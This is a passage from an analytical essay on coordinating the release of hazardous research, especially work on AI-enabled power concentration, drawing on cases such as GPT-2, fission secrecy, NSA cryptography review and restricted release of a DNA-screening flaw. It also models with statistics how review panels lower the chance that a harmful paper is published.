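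The Brown team had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. A reply might have led to a conversation about whether to release the copy, though there is no evidence that it would have changed the team's mind. OpenAI was in touch with other researchers who had built similar models, some of whom were also cautious. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their own model, Grover, in stages. The Brown team built its copy by adapting Grover's code, so Grover's partial release helped the team get around OpenAI's.

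Leahy's restraint did not keep a large copy of GPT-2 off the internet, because the Brown team released one. This is how the curse works, but it isn't clear that the release was a mistake. The students had better grounds than most for saying that others would do the same, since others already had. OpenAI published the full model before the end of the year. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) estimates that training a comparable model from scratch now costs around $20, and notes that much larger ones are openly available. He also quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld the model and who compares such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

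Copying GPT-2 took money, computing power and some weeks of work. A researcher who has read or guessed the main idea of a power-concentration analysis could write up a version in a few days at almost no cost. One author's decision not to publish would therefore probably delay others even less than withholding GPT-2 did, unless the idea was hard to find or guess.

### The milk-supply paper

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University that modelled a poison attack on the American milk supply. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Wein and Liu wanted better pasteurisation, testing of all milk before delivery, and compulsory compliance with federal guidelines that were then voluntary. Their paper resembles a power-concentration analysis that reveals a vulnerability to get it fixed.

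BioEd Online reported that the journal had planned to publish on 25 May but postponed to consider the health department's concerns. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, had written to Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, calling the research a "roadmap for terrorists". After the two sides talked for several weeks, the academy published the paper in late June, about four weeks late. Alberts wrote in an editorial, quoted by The Scientist, that the paper was published "as originally accepted".

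Alberts (2005), in *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, said that the paper raised important issues about what belongs in the open scientific literature. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, he defended publishing it by arguing that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from it about quantities, and that anyone with web access could already find everything else in it that mattered. He also thought that publication could help people defend against an attack.

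The academy delayed publication to hear the officials out, then published the paper and gave its reasons publicly. That seems a reasonable way to handle an objection from someone with relevant knowledge and a possible interest in silence. The health department might have known things about terrorists that the academy did not, but it was also responsible for the Food and Drug Administration, whose voluntary guidelines the paper found inadequate. The academy had a stake too, because its journal had already accepted the paper. A researcher who shows a company an analysis of the company's own controls will have the same difficulty interpreting the reply, but can at least ask which passage would help an attacker and how.

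Alberts's argument has a weakness that also affected the horsepox debate. Even if each fact in a paper is public, collecting the facts and working out what follows from them may take skill that most attackers lack. If it didn't, there would have been little reason to publish the paper. No one is publicly known to have used the paper to plan an attack, but, as with horsepox, that is only weak evidence that publishing it was safe.

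The consultation also came too late to keep the general idea private. Wein had described the scenario in a *New York Times* essay in May, and the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* traces the start of the controversy to that essay. By June the academy could decide only whether to release the details. Its control over those was limited too, because Wein and Liu had not promised anyone that they would accept a refusal. If the academy had refused, they could have tried another journal, as the horsepox team did after two rejections.

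## Shared review, agreed norms and restricted release

In shared review, authors all submit their work to a single panel and agree in advance to follow its verdict. Wein and Liu had made no such agreement, so they could have taken their milk paper elsewhere after a refusal. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have tried arrangements close to this, and looser ones in which authors agree on a norm or show the sensitive part of their work only to vetted readers.

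### One panel instead of 20 consultations

If each of the 20 authors in the standard example consults four colleagues of their own and follows the average opinion, at least one still publishes the harmful paper 22.5% of the time. Each group is reliable, but the paper is published if any one of the 20 groups misjudges it. If all the authors send the paper to the same five reviewers and accept their average judgement, the chance falls to 1.3%. It would still be 1.3% with 200 authors, because they would all follow the same judgement.

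The authors have to follow the reviewers' verdict, not just take it into account. If each author instead averages their own estimate with those of the five shared reviewers and publishes when the result is above zero, the chance of release rises from 1.3% to 3.6%. The 20 decisions are then very similar, but the most optimistic author can still publish in a close case.

Competing panels also reintroduce repeated chances for a harmful paper to be approved. If six organisations each had a board that decided by majority, and each board judged the same harmful paper, at least one would approve it 17% of the time. Allowing an author to resubmit an unchanged paper until the panel approves it has the same effect.

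A panel also needs a rule for combining five opinions into one decision. For the next table, we assume that the reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that each reviewer favours publication if their own estimate is above zero and reports that estimate honestly. We also assume that the panel judges each paper once, nobody leaks the paper, and every author follows the decision.

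| Rule for five reviewers | Passes a paper worth -1 | Passes a paper worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approves | 57.8% | nearly 100% |
| One appointed reviewer decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| A majority approves | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| The average estimate is above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five approve | about 0.01% | 42% |

Under the top rule, a panel is no better than five authors acting alone. Appointing one person to decide is much safer but ignores the other four opinions. Averaging does slightly better than a majority vote because it accounts for how strongly each reviewer feels.

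Even when a mistake could be catastrophic, a panel can be very cautious without giving every member a veto. Suppose that papers worth -1 and +1 are equally common, and that releasing a bad one is ten times as regrettable as withholding a good one. If the five estimates average m, the odds that the paper is good are e^(10m) to 1. The panel should publish only when those odds exceed 10 to 1, which requires an average above 0.23. Under this rule it publishes 0.3% of the harmful papers and 96% of the beneficial ones, while requiring unanimity would let through only 42% of the beneficial ones.

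All these figures get worse if the reviewers tend to make the same errors. When half the variance in their errors is common to all five, reviewers who average their estimates approve the harmful paper 9.8% of the time, and the rate is the same for an author who consults friends.

Review by a single panel also gives a good paper only one chance of approval, instead of one for each author who might publish it. Suppose that everyone in the field is too cautious and underestimates each paper by one standard deviation. Twenty authors acting alone would still almost certainly publish a paper worth +1, since each has an even chance of judging it worth publishing. A panel that is equally cautious and goes by its members' average estimate would reject the paper half the time, and nobody else could then release it. The choice of panel members therefore matters more than any one author's choice of advisers.

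### An agreement to withhold: fission research, 1939–40

Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and France to keep secret any experiments that would show whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, and physicists at Columbia University asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team had already published one result in March. In April Joliot refused to stop publishing, which ended the agreement after a few weeks, and the Columbia group released its own papers.

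A second attempt, in 1940, went better. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee under the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body in Washington. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it advised them which to hold back. Authors didn't lose credit, because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and could print it later with that date. In 1941, for example, physicists submitted papers on the discovery of plutonium, which *Physical Review* published in 1946. By then the government's bomb project had long replaced the voluntary system with official secrecy, and the end of the war allowed some of the withheld work to appear.

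The committee succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the war had given American physicists a common purpose. It could also intervene at the journals, since physicists had to publish in them to be read. Its coverage was incomplete at first, and in June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first element heavier than uranium, which dismayed British scientists.

Attentive readers can also learn where to look when publication on an active research topic suddenly stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

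Researchers on power concentration could easily protect credit in the same way, by depositing a dated copy of a paper with a custodian and publishing it when the danger had passed. They would find it harder to identify everyone who might write on the subject, and they have no equivalent of the journals. If they kept publishing general work on the topic and withheld only the details, they could also avoid the kind of inference Flerov drew from missing papers.

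### Review by a government agency: cryptography in the 1980s

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, which had until then been largely the business of governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, worried that foreign governments would use the methods to protect their messages. Its director, Bobby Inman, called for talks with the researchers. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from professional societies in mathematics, computing and engineering, as well as the NSA's general counsel.

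In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could explain its concerns and ask for changes, but authors could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research without making the country safer.

Some authors submitted papers, but the arrangement never bound the rest of the field, and the agency could do little when it objected. In 1989, for example, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, an employee who had designed new encryption methods. The agency asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a copy had reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following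 year.

The case also shows why authors might distrust such a reviewer. The NSA knew more than anyone else about how an enemy could use an encryption method, but it also wanted to read other people's messages, which strong public encryption would make harder. The kind of encryption it worried about now protects ordinary bank payments, so a field that had always deferred to the agency might have given up a very large benefit.

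An author who sent an analysis of executive power to the executive branch, or one about an AI company to that company, would face a worse version of the same difficulty. Voluntary outside review could still work if the reviewing body did not answer to anyone the papers describe. Its first members could reasonably be former officials and former company staff from several countries. They could ask an agency or company a narrow factual question, such as whether a certain control exists, without giving it a say over publication.

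### An advisory board: the influenza papers of 2011–12

The two virology groups that made bird flu contagious between mammals in 2011 were close to publishing before anyone reviewed the risk. Lewis and colleagues recount that Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands presented his team's work at a conference in Malta that September. He had sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other group, had sent one to *Nature*.

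The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how sensitive fields share information, describes the board as a panel of up to 25 experts that the government set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks. In December the board advised the authors to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods. The following month leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

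The board's plan required a way to give the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them, and nobody managed to set one up in time. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and Fouchier explained that his virus was less lethal to the laboratory animals than early reports had suggested. In March the board reviewed the revised papers and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board's original advice.

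Fouchier's paper passed because the board decided by majority, and a unanimity rule would have kept it unpublished. The vote also shows how far informed people can disagree after months of discussion. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments for and against publication largely unresolved.

Wasil and colleagues credit the board and the pause with giving time to develop new safety standards, and the government did introduce policies for vetting such research before funding it. But they also note that nobody has to follow the board's recommendations, that the US requirements for reviewing dangerous research apply only to work that certain agencies fund, and that some scientists have said they would have published a paper whatever the board advised. In this dispute the authors and journals did wait, perhaps because the government was funding some of the work and the dispute was attracting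 worldwide attention.

A board for power-concentration analyses would have neither advantage. It could improve on the influenza case if it were set up before a dispute began and heard about projects while they were still being planned. A government shouldn't appoint its members, for the same reason that the NSA was a poor judge of cryptography, so universities or several independent funders would have to appoint them. The board would also need a working way to share details with some people and not others, which the influenza board lacked.

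### A joint warning: mirror life

Authors sometimes agree that the public should know about a danger but want the first account of it to be careful. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. No such organism exists. The scientists feared that one could evade the defences of people, animals and plants, and they recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article.

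The signatories included people who had worked towards making such an organism and had changed their minds. They also included Inglesby, Esvelt, Endy and Relman, who had all taken part in earlier arguments about dangerous publications. The group discussed the problem privately for months and withheld its conclusions until its members had agreed on a text. After publication, scientists at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed which lines of research should stop. Some chemists objected to the answers because they feared that restrictions would also cover harmless work on mirror-image molecules.

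Joint publication pools the judgement of many people before the irreversible step. It also settles the wording, so that 38 experts don't each publish their own version and reveal different sensitive details. The list of names gives readers some evidence of motive, because scientists who call for an end to their own line of research are probably not doing it to advance their careers. But people choose whether to sign, and anyone who thought the warning itself was a mistake would have stayed off the list, so 38 signatures are weaker evidence for publishing than 38 votes in favour from a panel chosen beforehand.

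The signatories thought a mirror organism was at least ten years away, so a few months of private discussion carried little risk. Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup may be more urgent, but a joint warning still seems well suited to general accounts of the risk, especially if people from rival companies and opposing political parties sign it. Hadshar thinks such work stirs up opposition by presenting one side as the threat, and a text with signatories from both sides would be less likely to do that. A joint warning would do little for a paper containing a method, because working instructions are convincing without 38 signatures.

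### Restricted release: a flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI protein-design tools could disguise such sequences from that software. They tested this only in computer simulations, so nobody knows how many of the disguised proteins would have worked.

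Horvitz had been preparing the study for a workshop on AI and biology. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz and Wittmann then worked confidentially with screening companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to repair the software. They modelled this on computer security, where the finder of a flaw normally keeps it secret until the maker has fixed it. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), written by Horvitz, explains that they delayed disclosure until companies had widely adopted the repair.

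During the project, the team had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a practical test suggested by Jacob Beal, who worked on the screening software at RTX BBN Technologies. Anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. There was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them", Beal said, but there was also no reason to tell people outside that group.

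Once the repair was in place, the team spent weeks asking government agencies and biosecurity experts how much to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first version as too vague to reproduce. The team then faced the same problem the influenza board had in 2012, which is that the details scientists need to check a result are often the ones that would help somebody misuse it.

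Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* that October, two years after the project began. They placed the sensitive data and code with a third party, the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which controls access. A researcher who wants access has to state their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be, from low-risk summaries to the software itself.

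The withheld part has no fixed release date, but under the rules IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue. The Microsoft team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this indefinitely. Microsoft Research believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard, and recommends the approach to other fields. Most of these details come from the people who designed the system, and an outsider can't easily tell how well the vetting works.

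This is the most promising precedent for a paper that reveals a gap in a safeguard, because it separates the warning from the method. The public learned that screening had a weakness and that companies had repaired it. However, the biologists knew who could fix the flaw, and those companies wanted it fixed. An author writing about power concentration might lack both advantages. If the gap is in an AI company's internal controls, the company could fix it but might not want to. A gap in a country's constitution may take a decade to close, and legislators would have to debate it in public.

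The other advantage was that the dangerous part consisted of data and code, which are hard to memorize. The dangerous part of a political analysis may be an idea that a reader could remember and pass on in two sentences, even after signing a confidentiality agreement. If 50 vetted readers each have a 1% chance of leaking such an idea, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. An author could reduce that risk by giving a company's auditors only the passage about that company, and by telling legislators what rule to adopt but not exactly how someone would exploit its absence.

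Deciding who counts as a legitimate reader would also be harder. In biology, a scientist at a recognised laboratory with a relevant project is a plausible applicant. For work on power concentration, the applicants best placed to use it defensively, such as senior officials and company security staff, may work for the people Forethought worries about. A custodian could require applications from two institutions that check each other, such as a ministry and the parliamentary committee that oversees it, and give both the same material at the same time.

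### Proposals for AI research

AI researchers have proposed several versions of these arrangements for their own papers. One of the simplest appeared in March 2020 in the comments on *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). A reader thought that uncertainty about information hazards was making people withhold too much, and suggested "info hazard peer review", or an explicit rule that authors working on certain issues should ask at least five peers from different organisations whether to publish.

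The rule is right to call for independent opinions. In the standard example, an author who averages their own estimate with those of five independent peers publishes the harmful paper 0.7% of the time. But if 20 authors each ask a different five, the chance that at least one publishes is 13%. If the forum had named the same five peers for everyone and asked all authors to accept their verdict, the rule would have been a form of shared review.

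The commenter conceded that the idea needed more work, and it's unclear whether anyone did that work. Other readers of the post gave general reasons why new institutions fail. One thought most attempts to build them for a field fail without support from the people in it, and that each failure makes the next attempt harder because people expect it to fail too. Another said that designers overestimate how much time people will volunteer, and that good habits are often worth more than formal institutions. These are sensible warnings for anyone planning a panel for a few dozen researchers who already have too much to read.

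Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, published six recommendations in 2021 for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its project on publication norms also raised the idea of a shared pool of experts who would advise on difficult decisions under strict confidentiality agreements. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists and science-fiction writers, who are practised at imagining how technology goes wrong. Researchers who followed the advice might earn a certificate. The Partnership had not started such a service when it raised the idea.

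The project listed ways uncoordinated caution can fail. An organisation might delay a release to work on safeguards, only for a competitor to launch a similar system without them. A careful team might publish the parts it thinks are safe, and a student might reconstruct the rest. A company might withhold work to protect commercial secrets and call this responsibility. The Partnership suggested clearing low-risk work quickly so that reviews don't become a burden that researchers avoid.

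It also distinguished several ways to schedule a release. An author can wait until safeguards are ready, publish in stages, set a date in advance, or wait for an event such as another group's imminent publication. Committing to reconsider on a fixed date is useful in this field because revealing a gap usually becomes less dangerous once somebody closes it. But each reconsideration is another chance to release a harmful paper by mistake, so the same panel should handle it each time and ask what has changed since the last one.

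Wasil and colleagues made more detailed proposals to AI companies in 2023. Each company would set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim each abstract, exempt most papers, and recommend publishing, withholding or editing the rest, perhaps within two weeks. Companies would decide for themselves whether the recommendations were binding. OpenAI had listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected three to ten decisions to need a full review at the rates of the time. They noted that a board member might fear retaliation for opposing a paper that the company's leaders wanted to publish. If the paper were about the leaders' own power, a member would more likely fear retaliation for approving it.

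A board in each company would improve that company's decisions, but several boards would still be judging similar findings. With six boards, that arrangement let a harmful paper through 17% of the time. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an outside organisation could eventually run a single board for the whole industry.

Their other main proposal, "responsive release", deals with credit. Researchers with a sensitive finding write it up, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private archive with a statement of why they withheld it. They publish only when another team publishes something sufficiently similar, or after a set period if nobody does. The seventeenth-century scientist Robert Hooke did something comparable when he published a law of physics as an anagram, which established that he had found it first without revealing it. The proposal's authors acknowledge that two teams may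 still end up sharing the credit, that somebody has to judge what counts as similar, and that useful safety findings may stay hidden, so they suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption.

For power-concentration analyses, I would change the trigger for release from the archive. If an obscure writer posts a dangerous method and a respected institute responds by releasing its own version, the institute confirms that the method works and brings it to far more readers. Someone should first check whether confirmation would do further harm. The archive would also be valuable because its custodian could confidentially tell an author that two people had already deposited the same idea and decided against publishing it. That would give the author much better evidence than colleagues' silence does, without anyone having to announce the idea.

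It is unclear whether any AI company set up a board or an archive of this kind. Some companies already had internal reviews when Wasil and colleagues were writing. Wasil and colleagues cite a DeepMind committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors about possible harms before the Partnership published its recommendations, and later added a checklist and an ethics review. Norms in AI research have changed, but these proposals may have contributed little to that change.

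### What a panel for this field would involve

A field of a few dozen people probably produces few papers a year that need a full review. A coordinator could clear general surveys within a day or two, and a panel of five could review the handful of papers that contain a method or reveal an open gap. Authors would have to agree before submitting to follow the panel's verdict, and the panel would have to state its voting rule before reading anything. The panel should also tell an author which passages caused a refusal, since removing them may be enough.

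The panel would need a deadline, because a late warning can be useless. If the reviewers miss it, the author could publish the warning but not the method. An urgent case, such as an official who is about to gain unchecked control of an AI system, would need a faster route with perhaps two or three reviewers. In the standard example, a panel that averages three estimates approves a harmful paper 4.2% of the time instead of 1.3%, which may be acceptable if it allows a decision the same day.

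A panel would gradually learn things that no author knows. If three people submitted the same idea within a few months, the reviewers could infer that it was easy to find and that withholding it would delay others only briefly. They would also see how often they disagreed, which would give the field its first measurement of how widely honest estimates vary. The panel could check its verdicts by returning to old papers after a few years, when people might know whether somebody had closed the gap or rediscovered the idea.

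However, the panel's archive would hold the field's most dangerous ideas in one place, and the people the papers warn about would have good reason to want it. The panel could reduce this risk by returning or deleting papers after each decision and keeping only a short description of the type of finding. The Partnership on AI warned that review processes can create gatekeepers and concentrate power, which would be embarrassing in a field that studies the dangers of concentrated power. Fixed terms for reviewers, appeals heard by different people and published statistics on refusals would help, although each appeal gives a harmful paper another chance to be approved.

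It is unclear whether any group that studies power concentration has adopted one of these arrangements. Authors in the field comment on one another's drafts, but the comments aren't binding. A company or institute could run an internal board without mentioning it, and an agreement to withhold a finding would work best if outsiders never heard of it. Restricted release would take the most money and administration, because somebody would have to vet readers for years. A shared archive could start with one trusted custodian and a few authors willing to deposit what they have decided not to publish.

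## Limits of coordination in an open research community

A shared panel restrains only the authors who agree to follow it. Anyone in the field can post an analysis in an evening, and some authors will never have heard of the panel or won't want to take part.

### Authors who stay outside

Suppose that 15 of the 20 authors in the standard example follow a panel that averages five estimates, while the other five act on their own judgement. The harmful paper stays unpublished only if the panel rejects it and none of the five outsiders overestimates it badly enough to publish. The chance of release is therefore

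1 - (1 - 0.0127) × (1 - 0.159)^5 = 58%.

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of outsiders. The last column is for outsiders who are less cautious than members and overestimate the paper's value by half a standard deviation on average.

| Authors outside the panel | Chance of release | Chance of release if outsiders are less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 17% | 32% |
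| 2 | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 20 (no panel) | 97% | nearly 100% |

Most of a panel's benefit comes from the last people to join. The first five members lower the chance of release from 97% to 93%, while the last five lower it from 58% to 1.3%. A new panel would therefore seem to achieve little, and its first members might reasonably doubt that joining is worthwhile.

The last column may be closer to the truth, because people who worry least about information hazards have the least reason to submit their work. But some outsiders will be unusually careful people who show their drafts to nobody, so outsiders as a whole may not be less cautious.

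Partial agreement works better for findings that are hard to think of. If each author has a one-in-four chance of having the idea, the panel with five outsiders lowers the chance of release from 55% to 19%.

Outsiders can also correct for the curse without joining anything. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds, in a reply to readers, that people don't need identical starting beliefs to do this. If each of the five outsiders published only when they estimated the benefit at more than 1, instead of more than 0, the chance of release would fall from 58% to 12%, a better result than recruiting four of the five. Experiments by Joshua Lewis and his co-authors suggest that many people would not adjust this much unaided, but a simple public norm ("want a clear margin of benefit, because others can publish this too") could reach people who would never submit to a panel.

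### Forums, newsletters and preprint servers

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected companies use the model to strengthen their defences. Forum writers soon applied Forethought's report on coups to these events. One argued that the model made some routes to a coup more plausible, and that Glasswing helped defenders but left a private company to decide who could protect themselves. The writer, who was posting on that forum for the first time, invited criticism, but it could only arrive after the post was public. A commenter replied that their own first post, earlier that year, had drawn on much the same intuition.

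The post mainly combined a public report with public news, so it probably gave little help to anyone planning a coup. But two newcomers had similar ideas within months of each other, and an established author looking for colleagues to consult would probably not have known either of them.

LessWrong's automated filter rejected another post on the same subject under the site's rule against AI-written work, but the full text stayed readable below the rejection notice. The filter was never meant to catch information hazards. LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI text, but its updated rules still count a post as human writing if the author used AI only to research or develop the argument. A newcomer could describe a dangerous method in their own words without breaking either rule.

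Keeping rejected posts visible has a use. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member describes reading them, along with the moderators' comments, to learn what the site would not accept. To stop a dangerous post, moderators would have to give up this openness and take down the text.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have stricter gates, but these also filter for quality. The largest server, arXiv, requires first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author, according to The Next Web. The Decoder reports that its computer science section now takes review and position papers only after peer review, though it still accepts ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a social science server, stopped taking most papers about AI, including theories about its future, for about three months. Its director,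 Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was partly meant to encourage authors to distribute such work elsewhere, which does not help someone trying to contain a hazard.

It may be impossible to put all work through a shared review before publication, but a few venues reach most of the field's readers, and some already check newcomers' work before posting it. These venues could ask each author whether a text contains a method that someone could misuse, and offer a confidential opinion before posting it. Authors who refused could still publish in their own newsletters, but many newcomers would probably welcome the advice.

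### Do AI tools create more able authors?

If AI tools help more people work out and write up an analysis, most of these new authors will be outside any panel. No figures exist for power-concentration research, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

Contaldi (2026) compared the mathematics papers submitted to arXiv in September 2025 and September 2026, excluding those also listed under computer science. Submissions more than doubled, from 3,945 to 8,203, while the number of distinct authors grew by 64%, to 13,536. He attributed 67% of the growth in submissions to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. Single-author papers increased 2.7 times.

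Outside computer science, submissions began growing faster around February 2026, a few months after companies released AI models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Contaldi had one of these models do the analysis and write the first draft of his paper. The model took less than four hours, and he thinks the same work would normally have taken at least a week. He acknowledges that some unrelated change could have caused the faster growth, and that counting papers doesn't show which authors used AI or whether their results were any good.

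Other evidence is more doubtful. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues reported in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) that scientists who began drafting with AI produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. They dated each scientist's adoption of AI to the first month a detector flagged one of that scientist's abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet object in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that this method creates an apparent increase whether or not AI has any effect. They found the same pattern in simulated data with no effect and when they flagged real papers at random, probably because someone who posts many papers in a month has more chances to trigger the detector. Contaldi avoids this problem by comparing whole fields over the same dates.

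He found the largest increases in fields where people can do all their research at a desk, as they can for most power-concentration research. The evidence from economics, the closest field in his data, is weaker. Economics submissions were 17% above their earlier trend, compared with 27% for mathematics, and they had begun to grow faster around the end of 2024, before the newest tools arrived.

If the number of outsiders in the earlier example grew at the same rate as the number of mathematicians, it would go from five to about eight, and the chance of release would rise from 58% to 75%. In practice, AI may add fewer people who have a new idea than people who can write one up.

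Limiting each person's output would do little about this. Since October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month. According to The Insider (2026), arXiv said AI had removed the practical limit on how many papers one person could prepare, and the chair of its editorial advisory council blamed a relatively small share of authors for many of the poor papers. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were struggling to keep up. Yet *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) found that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that October. If most of the growth comes from new authors, as in mathematics, a limit per person won't stop it. Nor would the limit stop an author from publishing a dangerous method, since that takes only one paper.

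AI could also help authors judge whether to publish. An author with no suitable colleagues could ask a model for the strongest objections to publishing, and more accurate judgments would offset some of the risk added by the growing number of authors. However, asking might disclose the finding to the company that runs the model, which could be the company the paper is about. Authors can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, but authors who all consult the same model will still share its mistakes.

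### Reviewers with something to lose

Many of the people who could best judge a power-concentration analysis work for the companies and governments whose leaders it warns about. Forethought adds that overseers could be so far behind a company technically that they would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty in its systems. Outside reviewers would have the same difficulty checking a company's claims about its controls.

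Nobody has compared possible reviewers in practice, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Reviewer | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Best on its own systems and controls | Low if the paper concerns its leaders or a rival | Mainly to owners, who may prefer silence |
| Government | Best on military and official procedures | Low if the paper concerns officials | To courts and legislatures, but secrecy weakens this |
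| Funder | Broad view of the field, little inside knowledge | Moderate, though grantees may be afraid to disagree | Mainly to donors or a board |
| University | Strong on history, law and politics, weaker on unreleased AI systems | Fairly high, though companies and governments pay for some research | To academic rules and other scholars |
| Independent panel | Depends on its members | High if they have fixed terms and several sources of money | Weak unless it publishes its rules and hears appeals |

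Even a few reviewers with a conflict of interest can do a lot of damage. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority, and two members work for the institution a paper describes and always oppose papers about it. A warning worth +1 then needs the approval of all three other members, so its chance of passing falls from 97% to 60%. With only one such member, the chance would be 88%. Members with a conflict of interest might also be too lenient towards a paper that embarrasses a competitor.

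This is a strong reason to ask insiders only questions of fact, and to ask people whose interests conflict. Forethought wants governments to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. A legislature's technical staff would be valuable advisers on a paper about the executive, because they would understand the state's systems without working for the people who control them.

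Academics look like the best choice for most of the panel's voting seats, with former insiders filling the rest. An academic with a permanent post has less to lose than a researcher whose next grant depends on one foundation. Several funders could pay for the panel in advance for a fixed number of years, so that no single funder could end it after an unwelcome verdict.

### What gatekeeping has cost biosecurity

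People who work in biosecurity, the effort to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, have been cautious about information hazards for longer than people who study power concentration. Some effective altruists in biosecurity complain that this caution has made the field hard to enter. Senior people disagree about what counts as a hazard, and they often can't explain why a remark was dangerous without repeating the dangerous information. The critics add that one large funder effectively controlled efforts to bring in new people, and that its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time to explain their reasoning in person. Newcomers therefore had trouble learning the rules or arguing against them.

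Critics of secrecy in biosecurity think it has narrowed the field's thinking. According to one biosecurity researcher, some junior people focus on a short list of approved ideas because they consider those safe to discuss. Secrecy also makes it harder for advocates to persuade outsiders. One sympathetic professor could not see how the field expected to solve a problem it would not discuss. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and few governments would spend that without a detailed account of the threat.

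These are the views of a few people, several of them anonymous. A grantmaker replied that some of the secrecy had nothing to do with hazards, because organisations also kept quiet when explaining themselves would take time, might upset donors or might look bad. The grantmaker added that they could immediately be more open about many harmless subjects. Experts also disagree among themselves, not only with newcomers. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one biosecurity expert advises limiting secrecy so that people can solve problems better, while another advises handling information sensitively to support diplomacy.

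Gatekeeping can also weaken a panel's judgement. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who normally think differently, and that pressure to conform removes those differences. If newcomers learn what is dangerous from the same few people, panelists later recruited from among them will share one opinion, and their agreement will add little evidence.

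Power-concentration research is small and depends on few funders, so it could easily develop the same problem. The biosecurity critics suggest a written manual, a trusted person whom newcomers can ask in confidence, and a private forum with controlled access. The manual would be the easiest to produce. It could describe types of finding without giving a real method, and list which types an author can post freely, which need advice and which should go to a panel. Such a document can easily leave gaps. Existing guidance for biosecurity reading groups, for example, doesn't cover blog posts, tweets or conversations with AI models.

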